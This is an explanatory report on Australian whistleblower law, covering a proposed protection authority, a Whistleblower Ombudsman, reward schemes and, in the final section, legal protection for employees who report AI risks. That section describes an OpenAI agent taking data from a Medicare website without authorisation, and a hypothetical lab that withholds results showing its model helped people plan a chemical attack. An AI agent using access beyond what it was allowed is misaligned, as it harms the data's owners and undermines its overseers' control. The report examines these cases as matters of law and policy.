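| Claims cost too much or are too hard to prove | People with good evidence of retaliation drop their claims | Anonymous records from lawyers and advice services |

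A survey of random samples of employees would be the most useful of these, because it would include people whose reports went well and people who never made one. Employment records would be harder to use, because researchers cannot follow anonymous whistleblowers and creating a list of everyone who has reported their employer is dangerous.

ASIC could easily improve its own figures. It says confidentiality prevents it from commenting on its assessments of whistleblower reports, but it could, without identifying anyone, publish how many of the roughly 700 reports a year it closed for lack of evidence, how many belonged to another regulator and how many led to an investigation. It could do the same for retaliation. ASIC's *Scams and governance failures dominate misconduct report* (2026) lists allegations of whistleblower victimisation among the matters ASIC took further in the first half of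 2026, but gives no number.

The notices that agencies send the Ombudsman already contain much of the data needed on the public sector. They can show how often agencies find wrongdoing, but not whether the person who reported it still worked at the agency two years later. The Ombudsman would have to ask for that information.

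## Proposals for a protection authority, an ombudsman and rewards

Few whistleblowers can afford to take an employer to court, and ASIC did not win a retaliation case until 2025. A group of independent politicians therefore wants a new federal agency, the Whistleblower Protection Authority (WPA), to advise whistleblowers and investigate retaliation against them. The government prefers a smaller office that would serve only the public sector. Australia has also long debated whether to pay people whose reports lead to a large penalty or the recovery of unpaid tax.

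### The Authority in the 2025 bills

The parliamentary joint committee recommended a protection authority in its 2017 report. According to Mallesons, the committee thought it could investigate non-criminal reprisals and take them to the workplace tribunal or the courts on the whistleblower's behalf. The 2019 reforms did not include the authority.

Crossbenchers, the members of parliament who belong to neither the government nor the main opposition, revived the idea in February 2025. According to Andrew Wilkie's *Crossbenchers table Whistleblower Protection Authority Bill* (2025), Wilkie, a former intelligence analyst, would introduce a bill in the House of Representatives, seconded by Helen Haines, while Senators David Pocock and Jacqui Lambie took it to the Senate. The House bill lapsed in March, when Parliament dissolved for an election. The Senate restored its version, the "No. 2" bill,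 to the agenda in July.

Conventus Law's *Introduction of the Whistleblower Protection Authority Bill 2025* describes the proposed WPA as a separate statutory agency with a Commissioner and two deputies. A new joint committee of Parliament would consider proposed appointments and monitor the Commissioner's performance, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Whistleblower Protection Authority Bill 2025* (2025). A minister who wanted a compliant Commissioner would therefore have to submit the choice to a committee that includes members of other parties.

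The Authority's jurisdiction would extend to every federal whistleblower law. A bank teller, a tax office clerk and a carer in a company's nursing home could all contact it without first working out which statute applied. It would not cover state laws, so a nurse in a state hospital would still have to seek help elsewhere.

The Authority's staff would give information, advice and support to people who had reported wrongdoing or were considering doing so. The Authority could also investigate the mistreatment of whistleblowers and take enforcement action. In *Whistleblower Protection Authority Bill 2025 (No.2)*, a submission to the Senate inquiry, the Commonwealth Ombudsman observes that the bill appears to focus on "whistleblower protection issues". Clause 8 defines these as reprisals and failures by responsible people to prevent or mitigate them.

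That focus leaves the original wrongdoing mostly to other bodies. If a company sacked an accountant for reporting a fraud, the Authority would investigate the sacking, while ASIC or the police dealt with the fraud. Accountability Round Table, which campaigns for integrity in government, objects in its *ART Submission to the Inquiry into Whistleblower Protection Authority Bill 2025* that protection alone does not ensure that anyone corrects the wrongdoing. It also notes that the Commissioner could receive disclosures from anyone and act without a complaint. For example, if several people who had called the same company hotline lost their jobs within a year, the Commissioner could investigate even if they were all too frightened to complain.

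The WPA would work within the existing statutes, so it could not protect anyone they don't cover. A KPMG employee who reported a partner could get advice from the WPA, but it would still be unclear whether the corporate regime applied.

### The case for an Authority

The Human Rights Law Centre is one of the Authority's main supporters. Accounting Times quotes Kieran Pender, who counts nine federal whistleblowing laws and says the bill "sits on top and interacts with them". It also quotes Anthony Watson, a whistleblower who sued PwC and Lendlease in April 2022 and told senators two years later that the parties had spent millions of dollars on the single question of which set of whistleblower rules applied.

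An Authority could have told Watson early which rules it thought applied, but its opinion would not have bound PwC, Lendlease or a judge. Advice would help most before a person reports, when they can still choose a recipient to whom the law clearly protects disclosures. After they report, only a court or Parliament can resolve a real gap between two statutes.

A submission from The Australia Institute (2025), a think tank, lists supporting litigation in "strategic cases" among an Authority's functions. This may be the most valuable thing an Authority could do. If strong claims settle before trial, judges set no precedents and the next whistleblower faces the same uncertainty. A public body could fund a case to establish, for instance, whether an "improper state of affairs" must be of interest to a federal regulator, and the answer would help people who never go to court.

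The Australia Institute also reports a poll, conducted with the Human Rights Law Centre and the Whistleblower Justice Fund, in which 84% of Australians supported an Authority and 5% opposed one. All three organisations campaign for an Authority, and most people will approve of protecting whistleblowers if the cost isn't mentioned. The poll suggests that an Authority would not be unpopular, but it doesn't show whether this design would work.

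Support from people who run companies is more surprising. The Governance Institute of Australia, which has more than 7,500 members in governance and risk management, backed the bill's intent in its submission, *Inquiry into Whistleblower Protection Authority Bill 2025 (No. 2)* (2025). The law firm Mallesons has noticed more openness to an Authority, partly because it could take on some of the work organisations do to educate and protect whistleblowers. But the firm warns that an Authority with power to go to court could lead to more disputes.

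The Institute of Public Accountants argued to Treasury in 2026 for a central agency that could pass each disclosure to the right regulator and make existing regulators more accountable, Accountants Daily reports. The bill would only partly achieve the second aim, since it mainly deals with how people treat the whistleblower.

### Why the Senate committee rejected the bill

The Senate's legal and constitutional affairs committee received 31 submissions and held one public hearing. Its report, *Whistleblower Protection Authority Bill 2025* (2025), found that most of the whistleblowers who gave evidence had had a poor experience, and that many felt traumatised, isolated and fearful. The committee still recommended on 29 August 2025 that the Senate not pass the bill.

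The committee was partly concerned about duplication, because the Commonwealth Ombudsman already hears complaints about how agencies deal with whistleblowers and ASIC can already investigate retaliation in companies. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Whistleblower Protection Authority Bill 2025* (2025) raises the same concern, although it supports the investigation of protection issues. There is real overlap for public servants, but much less for company employees, because ASIC has to enforce all of corporate law.

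The committee also heard concerns about conflicts of interest. An agency that has spent months advising a whistleblower cannot easily investigate the accused manager impartially, and the manager is entitled to an impartial investigator. Separate teams would help, but both would answer to the same Commissioner. This is probably the best objection to the bill, and its supporters should consider giving either the advice or the investigations to another body.

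Another criticism was that the Authority would be structured like the National Anti-Corruption Commission, with far-reaching powers to investigate. Such powers are better suited to suspected bribery than to a workplace dispute over cut shifts. However, the best evidence of why a manager acted is often in emails that the whistleblower has never seen. Without the power to demand those emails, the Authority would often have to choose between two people's accounts.

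The easiest problem to fix is the apparent lack of immunity, which one more clause could remedy. The Ombudsman pointed out that the bill would let whistleblowers report to the Authority but did not seem to protect them from liability for doing so. An official who revealed a taxpayer's affairs while asking the Authority for help might therefore commit an offence.

Whistleblowers may still need a body of their own despite these criticisms. The committee reached its conclusion largely because it thought it prudent to let the government first finish its second stage of reforms to the PID Act. It asked the government to consider the inquiry's evidence in those reforms and in Treasury's review of the corporate and tax regimes. This divided a proposal for one body between two processes. The PID Act reforms cover federal officials and Treasury's review covers companies and tax, so neither is well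 placed to produce an authority for both.

Senators David Shoebridge, of the Greens, and David Pocock wrote dissenting reports. Opposition senators added comments but did not formally dissent. Government News' *Senate committee report backs whistleblower authority* quotes a passage calling an Authority "the infrastructure of trust" and attributes it to a bipartisan report. The passage almost certainly comes from a dissent, because the majority recommended against the bill.

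Wilkie harshly criticised both major parties in *Labor and Liberal parties refuse to immediately start supporting whistleblowers* (2025), but conceded that the bill "could be improved". He objected to waiting, and to making the Authority only a small part of an amended PID Act.

The government responded to the committee on 2 April 2026, according to the Parliament of Australia, seven months after the report. It has not established an Authority. In May, during debate on a bill to repeal some secrecy offences, Andrew Wilkie's *Whistleblower reforms amendment* (2026) again called on the government to establish one, along with a rewards scheme. It complained that Labor had made only small changes after promising whistleblower reforms in 2021.

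### The government's Whistleblower Ombudsman

Attorney-General Michelle Rowland announced the government's alternative within a week of the committee's report. A Whistleblower Ombudsman would sit inside the Office of the Commonwealth Ombudsman and oversee the PID Act. Partis reports in *Human rights advocates welcome proposed Whistleblower Ombudsman* that Rowland aims to clarify and strengthen protections and simplify the procedures for making a disclosure. Pocock welcomed the new office but said he would keep pressing for a dedicated Authority (The Point, 2025).

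The office would be quick to set up, because the Commonwealth Ombudsman already has staff who know the PID Act and receives agencies' notices about their cases. But it would not cover companies. The Ombudsman's existing reputation could also deter officials who think it mishandled an earlier complaint.

The Attorney-General's Department consulted on a draft bill from 10 September to 1 October 2025 and received 16 submissions. Besides creating a Whistleblower Ombudsman, the bill would rewrite parts of the PID Act to make rights, duties and procedures easier to follow. The most controversial change would require officials to complain to the Ombudsman before taking a report outside government.

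If a scientist at a federal laboratory reports that a colleague has falsified a safety certificate, and the laboratory misses its deadline to investigate, the present Act lets her go to a newspaper the next day, provided she meets the other conditions. Under the draft bill, she would first have to complain to the Whistleblower Ombudsman. That could be useful, since the office might get a slow laboratory moving without publicity, and her complaint would prove that she had tried. But she would have to wait for a second body because the first had failed to act in time, and the length of that wait would depend on the office's budget. Several submissions raised the question of resources.

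In Human Rights Watch's joint submission, fourteen organisations considered the gatekeeper role unworkable. They had a good point, because the office that helps an official to use the Act would also control when the official could go to the press. The Senate committee had just heard doubts about a similar conflict, in which a single agency would both support whistleblowers and investigate their complaints. The organisations welcomed the government's commitment to reform and thought the bill could go "a significant way" towards better protection, but not in its draft form.

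Even an official who got past the gatekeeper might be able to reveal less than now, because of the new list of prohibited harms that worried Bendall, the acting Ombudsman.

In November 2025 the department said it had used the submissions in its further work on the bill. There is no sign that the government had introduced the bill in Parliament by early December 2026. The existing rules on outside disclosures still apply.

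### One complaint, two bodies

| | Whistleblower Protection Authority | Whistleblower Ombudsman |
|---|---|---|
| **Independence** | A new statutory agency, with a parliamentary committee to consider appointments | A new office within the existing Commonwealth Ombudsman |
| **Sectors covered** | Everyone under a federal whistleblower law, including company employees | The federal public sector |
| **Support** | Advice and assistance before and after a report | Help for officials who use the PID Act |
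| **Investigation** | Retaliation and failures to prevent it, with or without a complaint | Complaints about how agencies have handled reports |
| **Enforcement** | Could take enforcement action | The department's summary lists no power to sue, and the Ombudsman's present recommendations do not bind agencies |

Suppose that six weeks after the meat inspector reports her colleague's false export certificates, her manager transfers her to an abattoir four hours from home and calls it a routine rotation.

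If the WPA existed, she could call it that afternoon. An adviser could tell her that the PID Act bans reprisals, that a claim under the Fair Work Act might be easier to prove, and that she should not copy the certificates to strengthen her case. The Commissioner could then investigate the transfer and obtain the manager's emails. If the emails showed that he moved her because of the report, the Authority could press the department to bring her back, and take enforcement action if it refused. Knowing this from the start, the department might well bring her back without a court case.

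If the inspector went to the Whistleblower Ombudsman instead, an investigator could obtain the same emails and reach the same view of the manager, and would then recommend that the department reverse the transfer. Most department heads would probably agree, because otherwise they would have to explain in writing to an outside body why they were keeping someone four hours from home. If this one refused, the inspector would have to hire a lawyer and sue. The Ombudsman's findings might help her, but she would still be paying for the case while driving eight hours a day or living in a motel.

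If she instead worked for a private meat exporter with no federal contract, the Whistleblower Ombudsman could not help her, but the WPA could investigate under the corporate regime. At present she would have to rely on ASIC or bring her own lawsuit.

The two bodies would therefore differ most when an employer refuses to back down and least in an ordinary dispute with a cautious department. The government could reduce the difference without a new agency by funding the Ombudsman to run test cases and letting its staff advise company employees. This would cost less than an Authority, but the Ombudsman's helping and investigating roles would still conflict.

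### The Treasury review

Section 1317AK of the Corporations Act required a review of the corporate and tax regimes as soon as practicable after July 2024. Treasury opened its consultation almost two years later, on 2 June 2026. In its announcement, *Review of tax and corporate whistleblowing* (2026), Treasury asks whether the laws are working as intended and mentions whistleblowers' access to justice and how well the laws encourage reports and discourage misconduct.

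The consultation paper addresses nearly every weakness in the corporate regime. Its questions cover partnerships, additional regulators, preparatory acts, compensation, penalties, anonymity and the rules for sharing information during an investigation. The government has said it wants the corporate and tax regimes to be consistent, so Mallesons sees a clear prospect that it will extend the tax regime's easier burden of proof to company whistleblowers.

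The Authority has a much smaller place in the review. When an audience member at a whistleblowing symposium in July asked whether the review covered it, Mulino said the review was "not looking at that explicitly" and promised to discuss it with the Attorney-General. His reply confirmed the problem with dividing the proposal between ministers, because each can treat part of it as the other's responsibility.

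Another member of the audience, Jeff Morris, who had been a whistleblower for 18 years, told Mulino that everything a whistleblower does is "for nothing" if the regulator does not do its job. Neither an Authority nor a reward would fix that by itself, because ASIC can still close a whistleblower's report even if she keeps her job and receives expert advice.

Treasury (2026) took written submissions, held roundtables and offered confidential discussions. It must now give the government a written report. Mulino said he would table the report in Parliament, which he understood would happen within 15 days. Treasury had posted no outcome by early December 2026, and the government has set no date for legislation. Mulino said he did not want the subject to drift, but that Treasury already accounted for about a quarter of the government's legislative agenda and the government was short of people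 to draft bills. The law therefore looks unlikely to change before mid-2027, unless Treasury recommends something small and urgent.

### How rewards work elsewhere

Neither the corporate regime nor the tax regime offers a reward for information. The consultation paper quoted in *Treasury considers reward system for whistleblowers* (Talwani, 2026) describes the present approach as relying on "perceived moral and civic obligations". It also acknowledges that reporting can damage a person's health, finances and job security.

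The United States has the most experience with rewards. *Financial Rewards for Whistleblowers in the Fight Against Economic Crime* (2025) describes the US programmes, which cover tax, securities fraud, foreign bribery, money laundering and breaches of sanctions. The United Kingdom has recently introduced a reward scheme for tax.

| Scheme | When it pays | Whistleblower's share |
|---|---|---|
| US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | The information leads to enforcement action with sanctions above US$1 million | 10–30% of the money collected |
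| US False Claims Act | Someone has defrauded the federal government, and the whistleblower sues on its behalf | Usually 15–30% of the money recovered |
| UK tax authority | The information leads to the recovery of more than £1.5 million | 15–30% of the tax recovered |

The British scheme pays rewards only when the tax recovered exceeds a threshold of roughly A$3 million. Suppose Australia copied it, and a bookkeeper told the Commissioner of Taxation that a restaurant chain was hiding its cash takings. If the tax office recovered $4 million, she would receive between $600,000 and $1.2 million. If it recovered $2.5 million, she would receive nothing, even though she had taken the same risk and could not have known the final sum.

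The British scheme also excludes people whom the law requires to disclose the information, according to the National Law Review. An Australian scheme with the same rule would exclude many tax practitioners, who have a legal duty to report certain misconduct by others in their profession. There is some logic in not paying people to do what the law already requires, but practitioners who report a colleague can lose their livelihoods as easily as whistleblowers who have no such duty.

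### Do rewards uncover more wrongdoing?

Supporters of rewards most often quote a statistic from a 2010 study by the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales. In American industries where whistleblowers could expect large rewards, employees exposed 41% of frauds, compared with 14% in other industries, the National Law Review reports.

The gap does not show that rewards triple the amount of fraud that comes to light, because the figures are shares of detected frauds and leave out those that nobody found. The comparison also depends heavily on health care, where the government pays many of the bills and ordinary staff can see false ones, so they might expose more fraud even without rewards. Still, health care is hard to credit with the entire difference of 27 percentage points, which fits the common-sense view that people are more willing to risk their careers if they might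 be paid for it.

Investigators have also come to support rewards. In 2024, Eliza Lockhart's research for the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, found that rewards with proper safeguards could make investigations of economic crime more effective. Ashurst reports that Nick Ephgrave, then director of Britain's Serious Fraud Office, called the case for rewards "unanswerable" and complained of a "brain drain" of intelligence to the United States.

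The SEC pays whistleblowers of any nationality, so an employee in Sydney who reports fraud at a company listed in New York could receive millions of dollars from the SEC, but nothing from ASIC. However, the SEC is not an eligible recipient under Australia's corporate regime, so the employee would have no Australian protection for that report and would be wise to report to ASIC as well.

Supporters also point to the money whistleblowers help recover. Whistleblowers' lawsuits under the False Claims Act have returned more than US$55 billion to the American government since Congress strengthened the law in 1986. Independent Australia's *Failure to protect whistleblowers comes at a billion-dollar cost* argues that Australian taxpayers lose billions because Australia has no similar law. The American total makes a large loss plausible, but it can't be scaled down to Australia by population, because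 the United States spends far more through private health and defence contractors and some of the money would have been recovered without a whistleblower.

The evidence on rewards is better than it was when the joint committee considered them in 2017. Tutton and Brand (2024), in *Corporate Whistleblowers and Financial Incentives*, point out that researchers have since published work on whether incentives are effective, and that the American and Canadian programmes are now old enough to evaluate carefully. In July 2024 the Senate committee that criticised ASIC recommended that the government consider rewards for substantiated reports.

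### What directors and companies fear

Almost 94% of the clients in Mallesons' 2026 survey opposed rewards. Rewards could encourage whistleblowers to report these organisations, so their opposition is weak evidence about whether rewards work. The AICD gives reasons that can be tested.

Its members fear that employees will bypass the company and go straight to a regulator. This would be a loss, because a company that hears of a faulty product can stop selling it straight away. The SEC's rules deal with part of the problem. If an employee reports inside the company and then goes to the SEC within 120 days, the SEC treats the information as if it had arrived on the date of the internal report, so the employee keeps their place ahead of anyone who went to the SEC in the meantime.

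The AICD also expects some people to delay a report so that the fraud, and therefore their reward, can grow. The Institute of Public Accountants, which supports capped rewards, would pay only people who disclose credible information as soon as they know of it, according to Accountants Daily. The condition is sensible, but regulators would find it hard to prove when a suspicion became knowledge, and an honest employee who spent three months checking the facts could miss the reward.

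Treasury shares the AICD's concern about low-value reports. ASIC already closes most whistleblower reports without further action, and people hoping for a reward would send more. But ASIC receives far more misconduct reports from the public than from whistleblowers. Even if rewards doubled the number of whistleblower reports and every extra one was worthless, the total number of misconduct reports would rise by only about 5%. Whistleblower reports may take longer to read than most, but the extra work seems to be a reason to hire more staff rather than to reject rewards.

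The AICD's warning of a "highly litigious" system applies mainly to the False Claims Act, which lets private citizens sue. Under the SEC and British schemes, the whistleblower supplies information and the authorities decide whether to act. Australia could adopt rewards of this kind without allowing any new kind of lawsuit against companies.

Mallesons suggests that rewards could deter some people from reporting because they would not want colleagues to think they did it for money. The law could let them decline a reward, but colleagues might still suspect that motive.

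### Reports that recover no money

Mulino told the symposium that he had no obvious argument against rewards but wanted to think through the consequences. He pointed out that some valuable reports save or recover public money, while others are just as difficult to make but bring the Commonwealth no money. He would not want big incentives for one type of whistleblowing and none for the rest.

This is a stronger objection than most of the AICD's. An engineer who reports that nobody has inspected the lifts in an office tower may save several lives but recovers no tax. If the company fixes the lifts at once, there may be no penalty either, and a percentage-based scheme would pay her nothing. A bookkeeper who exposes hidden cash takings could become a millionaire under the same scheme. Regulators might also start to favour reports that bring in money.

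Mulino suggested, as one possible answer, a pool in which money from cases with large recoveries could fund rewards in cases with none. Somebody would then have to put a value on results such as a safe lift, and officials would probably end up with a scale of fixed payments. The Institute of Public Accountants has proposed something similar but smaller, with a percentage for reports that recover tax and a flat fee for reports of breaches of the tax practitioners' code of conduct.

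A fixed payment would be fairer than a percentage but probably less effective at uncovering large frauds, because an executive on $400,000 a year is unlikely to risk their career for $20,000. Parliament would have to decide whether it mainly wants to buy information that regulators cannot get otherwise or to make up for what whistleblowers lose. Better compensation would serve the second aim more directly than rewards, which would not reach a person who can lose their career over a report that leads to no penalty.

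Rewards also arrive late. TerraCom's penalty came more than five years after the conduct, and a whistleblower has living expenses in the meantime. The AICD would prefer properly funded access to independent legal advice and other support, which would help whistleblowers from the start, whether or not their reports recovered any money. Advocates of an Authority want much the same. The government could fund this support by expanding existing services, such as the Human Rights Law Centre's, without waiting for Treasury's report or a new agency.

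## Reporting AI risks from inside a company

As of December 2026, Australia has no statute that sets safety duties for companies developing AI. They must obey the same privacy, consumer, workplace and online safety laws as other companies. According to Associated Press' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026), the government plans special duties for developers of "frontier" models, which official documents define as the most sophisticated models at the cutting edge of current capability. The government has not yet introduced a bill. Someone who wants to report an AI risk will therefore often be reporting something lawful, and protection under the corporate whistleblower regime is least certain for reports of that kind.

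### The rules for AI developers

In 2024 the government proposed mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings, including duties to test systems and allow human oversight. It dropped them in December 2025. According to MinterEllison's *Australia introduces a national AI plan*, the new plan ruled out a standalone AI Act and relied on existing laws. Critics in the University of Melbourne's *Australia’s national AI plan has just been released. Who exactly will benefit?* replied that more than 75% of Australians wanted AI regulation.

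The policy changed again in July 2026. White & Case's *Australian AI Update* describes a move from voluntary standards to a mandatory national framework, with legislation expected early in 2027. For now, the main AI policies are a voluntary safety standard and official guidance. Corrs Chambers Westgarth's *Five decisions that will define Australia's AI future* notes that neither is binding.

An incident involving OpenAI made the plans more specific. On 18 June 2026 one of the company's AI agents, which can act online without step-by-step instructions, took information from a Medicare statistics website without authorisation. OpenAI became aware of this in August but did not tell the government until mid-September, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), which draws on press reports and official documents. On 10 November Prime Minister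 Anthony Albanese announced six proposed duties for frontier AI companies:

- maintain security controls throughout development and deployment
- identify and manage serious risks from their models
- notify the government rapidly of incidents
- allow independent evaluation of their models
- maintain and publish safety and security frameworks
- respond to updated standards and rules.

A new regulator would enforce these duties with "significant" penalties. EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) reports that the government has set no date for introducing the bill. A smaller change, to privacy rules, takes effect on 10 December, according to Mills's *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers* (2026). Organisations will then have to explain in their privacy policies how they use computer programs to make significant decisions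 about people.

### Why it helps to allege a breach of law

An AI company that hides worrying test results will rarely break any of the financial laws or commit any of the serious Commonwealth offences that the corporate regime lists. Its employees then have to rely on the regime's vaguer categories: misconduct, an improper state of affairs, or a danger to the public.

The planned duties may help less than employees expect. So far the government has mainly talked about financial penalties, and a breach punishable only by a fine would not be on the Act's list unless Parliament or a regulation added it. The review of the OpenAI incident also asked officials to consider criminal penalties for "egregious" breaches, and a new offence for developers who fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by their models. Such offences would be on the list only if they carried a maximum prison term of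 at least 12 months. Otherwise an employee would have to argue that the company's breach was misconduct.

Suppose an Australian employee of OpenAI had learned of the Medicare incident in August and wanted to report the company's silence. Associated Press notes that it is unclear whether the incident broke any Australian law. Accessing restricted data can be a crime, but prosecutors would normally have to prove that a person intended it, and OpenAI has said the incident was unintentional. No law appears to have given the company a deadline for telling the government. The employee could have argued that weeks of silence about an intrusion into a government system were an improper state of affairs. That is a good argument, but no court has considered one like it.

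### Five people and four kinds of report

In the table below, "settled" means the Act or a court has clearly answered the question in the reporter's favour, "arguable" means a court could decide either way, and "unprotected" means the corporate regime does not cover the report. Each person must also have reasonable grounds for their suspicion, and whether they do depends on what they have seen.

| Report | Person and company | Recipient | Subject |
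|---|---|---|---|
| An employee of an Australian listed company tells ASIC that its claims about AI mislead investors | Settled | Settled | Settled |
| A worker tells the privacy or online safety regulator about a breach | Settled | Unprotected | Arguable |
| An engineer at a foreign lab's Sydney office tells a director that the lab has withheld dangerous test results | Settled | Settled | Arguable |
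| A contracted evaluator tells a director of the lab about a hazardous capability | Settled | Settled | Arguable |
| An unpaid tester does the same | Arguable if the lab invited the tester, otherwise unprotected | Settled | Arguable |

A report has to meet every condition, so one "unprotected" is enough to defeat it.

### Misleading investors

Suppose a listed software company tells the stock exchange that its AI processes 95% of insurance claims without human help. An analyst at the company sees in internal records that staff redo more than half of them. The Corporations Act bans misleading conduct in relation to shares, and the whistleblower provisions cover reports of breaches of that Act. ASIC enforces the ban and can receive the analyst's report. If she has misread the records, the Act still protects her as long as her suspicion was reasonable.

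Her case for protection would be weaker if the company had made the same claim only to customers. That would probably break the Australian Consumer Law, which the Australian Treasury's *Review of AI and the Australian Consumer Law* (2025) found broadly capable of dealing with AI products. But the consumer law is not one of the listed statutes, and most breaches of it cannot lead to prison, so the analyst would have to argue that misleading customers is misconduct or an improper state of affairs. She would probably succeed, since ASIC says in its guidance that an improper state of affairs may include practices that harm consumers, but the point is not settled.

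An employee with a safety concern at a listed company should therefore check what the company has told investors. If the company told them that a model had passed a safety test, and the employee has seen the model fail it, the employee can allege a breach of the Corporations Act as well as report a danger.

### Going straight to the specialist regulator

Suppose a health company trains its chatbot on patients' private messages without their consent. An employee emails the evidence to the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner, which enforces privacy law. The corporate regime does not protect that email, because the office is not on the list of recipients. It also does not protect an employee who tells the eSafety Commissioner, the online safety regulator, that a companion app sends sexual messages to children.

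A 2024 briefing by Reset.Tech Australia and the Human Rights Law Centre summarises a private discussion that November among people from journalism, law, technology and digital rights groups. It points out that none of Australia's four main digital regulators, which cover privacy, online safety, communications and competition, can receive a protected report. The bodies that can receive one tend to have no particular interest in digital concerns. The European Union, by contrast, has an online portal for reports under its digital services and digital markets laws.

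The briefing describes itself as early thinking and does not measure how many people the gap has affected. But its account of the law was still correct in mid-2026.

If the employee at the health company sent the same evidence to a director or to ASIC, the recipient would be eligible, but the subject matter would only arguably qualify. Most privacy breaches lead to civil penalties, so they are not on the list. However, Mallesons considers misuse of confidential information the kind of matter that may interest a regulator even if no law was broken. Justice Feutrill's narrower reading of "improper state of affairs" in *Reiche* could also help, since he included information that would assist "another Commonwealth authority". This produces an absurd result, because the Information Commissioner's interest in the matter may help the report qualify, but a report sent to the Commissioner would not.

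Workers are likely to make this mistake because government websites tell people to take privacy complaints to the privacy regulator. Someone who wants that regulator to have the information could report to ASIC, ask it to pass the report on, and consent to the use of their name.

### Dangerous results at a foreign lab

The hardest of these reports comes from an engineer in Sydney who works for the Australian subsidiary of an American AI lab. In 40 trials, people with no training asked a new model for help planning a poison-gas attack, and it gave useful help in 12. The lab released the model anyway. It left the results out of its published safety report, and no law required it to publish them.

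The engineer easily meets the first conditions, because the subsidiary is a company, the parent is a foreign corporation and a related company, and she is an employee. She can report to a director or senior manager of either company. It is less clear whether a colleague in San Francisco could use the Australian law. The Reset.Tech Australia and Human Rights Law Centre briefing says that people living abroad may in theory rely on it if they have a link to an Australian company or subsidiary, but warns that the law is complicated. Even the Sydney engineer should be careful, because immunity under Australian law may not stop the parent from suing her in an American court.

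### Is the model a "danger to the public"?

The Act's plain wording favours the engineer. The lab gave the public a tool that can help an amateur plan a mass killing, and conduct can be a danger even if it is lawful. Parliament also listed danger to the public separately from danger to the financial system, which would make little sense if the danger had to be financial.

The lab's lawyers would argue from the regime's purpose, citing Justice Feutrill's view in *Reiche* that Parliament had in mind information useful to federal regulators. No federal body yet regulates how dangerous a frontier model may be, so the lab would say that the test results don't help any regulator perform its functions.

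The plain reading is stronger. Justice Feutrill's remarks were tentative and are hard to reconcile with the protection of mine-safety reports in *Mount*. It would also be strange if reports of danger lost protection wherever the government had not yet appointed a regulator, since employees may then be the only people able to warn others. But Mallesons says only that safety concerns "could, perhaps" represent a danger to the public, and in *Where to from here?* it expects the courts to consider whether the regime covers safety at all. The engineer's position is therefore arguable.

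The planned AI regulator would make her case easier even if Parliament left the whistleblower provisions unchanged. Once a federal body was responsible for policing frontier models, withheld test results would plainly assist its work. The lab could then rely only on the strictest version of its argument, that the body must also be on the list of recipients.

The Act's wording is also a problem if the lab has not released the model. A model on the lab's own servers may not endanger anyone, and a plan to release it next month is not conduct that the lab "has engaged in". The engineer would do better to describe an improper state of affairs, which the Act does not limit to conduct that has already happened, and explain that the people deciding on the release have not seen the results.

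The lab's own promises could help her too. According to Mallesons, courts have said "improper" includes things not in accordance with truth, fact, reason or rule. If the lab has published a framework promising to disclose dangerous capabilities, leaving out the results breaks its own rule, and she should quote that rule in her report. The proposed duty to publish safety frameworks would give employees of every frontier company a similar rule to quote.

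### How likely, and how soon?

No court has said how probable a danger must be. The Act requires a "substantial and imminent danger" for emergency disclosures to the press, but its provision on ordinary reports uses neither adjective. Parliament presumably intended this difference, so the engineer should not have to show that an attack is imminent.

The explanatory memorandum refers to "significant risk", which could sensibly depend on both how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. Suppose experts put the chance that someone uses the model to kill 5,000 people at 1 in 1,000 each year. That averages five deaths a year, and few people would call a mine shaft that killed five people a year an insignificant risk. But a judge may not accept this arithmetic. An attacker would have to get past the model's safeguards, obtain the chemicals and use them successfully, and the lab would argue that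 each step makes the danger more speculative. It could also challenge the 1 in 1,000 estimate, since there would be little hard evidence for it.

*AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes the test in California's frontier AI law, SB 53, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than US$1 billion in damage. The Australian Act has no minimum number of victims, so a danger to a few people may be enough, but it also gives courts no guidance on rare catastrophes.

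The engineer can make her report harder to dismiss by stating that the 40 people had no training, that the usual safeguards were switched on, and that the model's help went beyond what they could find with a search engine.

### Evidence and disagreement

Mallesons summarises the case law on reasonable grounds as requiring more than "idle wondering" but less than a belief. An engineer who ran the trials and then read a safety report that omitted them has reasonable grounds, but someone who heard over lunch that the testers had "found something scary" probably does not. Even good evidence can fail if the company's own records contradict the allegation, as Mount found with the supposed secret commissions, so it would help the engineer to check that the missing results are not in an appendix.

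A report that only disagrees with the lab's safety policy would probably not be protected. Suppose the lab had published the results and concluded that its safeguards made the model safe enough to release, but the engineer thought 12 successes in 40 trials were too many. Unlike the PID Act, the corporate regime does not expressly exclude policy disagreements, but it protects disclosures of information rather than opinions. If she told a director only that the lab should be more cautious, her report would be unprotected.

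She could turn the same concern into an arguable report by adding facts, such as that the lab's own limit was 2 successes in 40, or that the testers had three days for work they said needed three weeks. The report would be much stronger if an executive had told the board there were 2 successes when there were 12, because deceiving the board is likely to be a breach of duty. She should keep any complaint about her own treatment, such as removal from the project after she objected, separate from these facts.

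### The AI Safety Institute, copied files and the press

The most obvious place to send the test results is the Australian AI Safety Institute. *Keep Australians safe* (Department of Industry, Science and Resources) says the government created the institute to monitor and test AI systems and give regulators independent advice. *Australia’s official plan for AI safety* (Bello y Villarino and Fraser, 2026) noted that it was still recruiting in March 2026. By July it had begun testing frontier systems, according to the Attorney-General's Department. The institute's staff are probably better able than ASIC's to judge what 12 successes in 40 trials mean.

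A report to the Institute is nevertheless unprotected. The lab could discipline the engineer for it or sue her for breach of confidence, even if she had already made a protected report to a director. She might still have a retaliation claim if the lab dismissed her partly because it feared she would go to ASIC next.

The simplest solution would be a regulation naming the Institute as a recipient, but the Act allows regulations to add only a "Commonwealth authority". The Institute may not count as one because it has no statute of its own. Until this changes, the engineer can report to ASIC and ask it to consult the Institute, but she cannot require it to.

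Copying the internal evaluations would be risky as well, because after *Boyle* the immunity probably does not cover gathering documents. More than 86% of the clients in Mallesons' 2026 survey were concerned about people collecting material in this way, although more than 60% of all respondents had never encountered it. The evaluation transcripts may also contain the dangerous instructions, so an engineer who took them home would create a smaller version of the risk she wanted to report. She can instead list the test names, dates and file locations, so an investigator knows what to demand.

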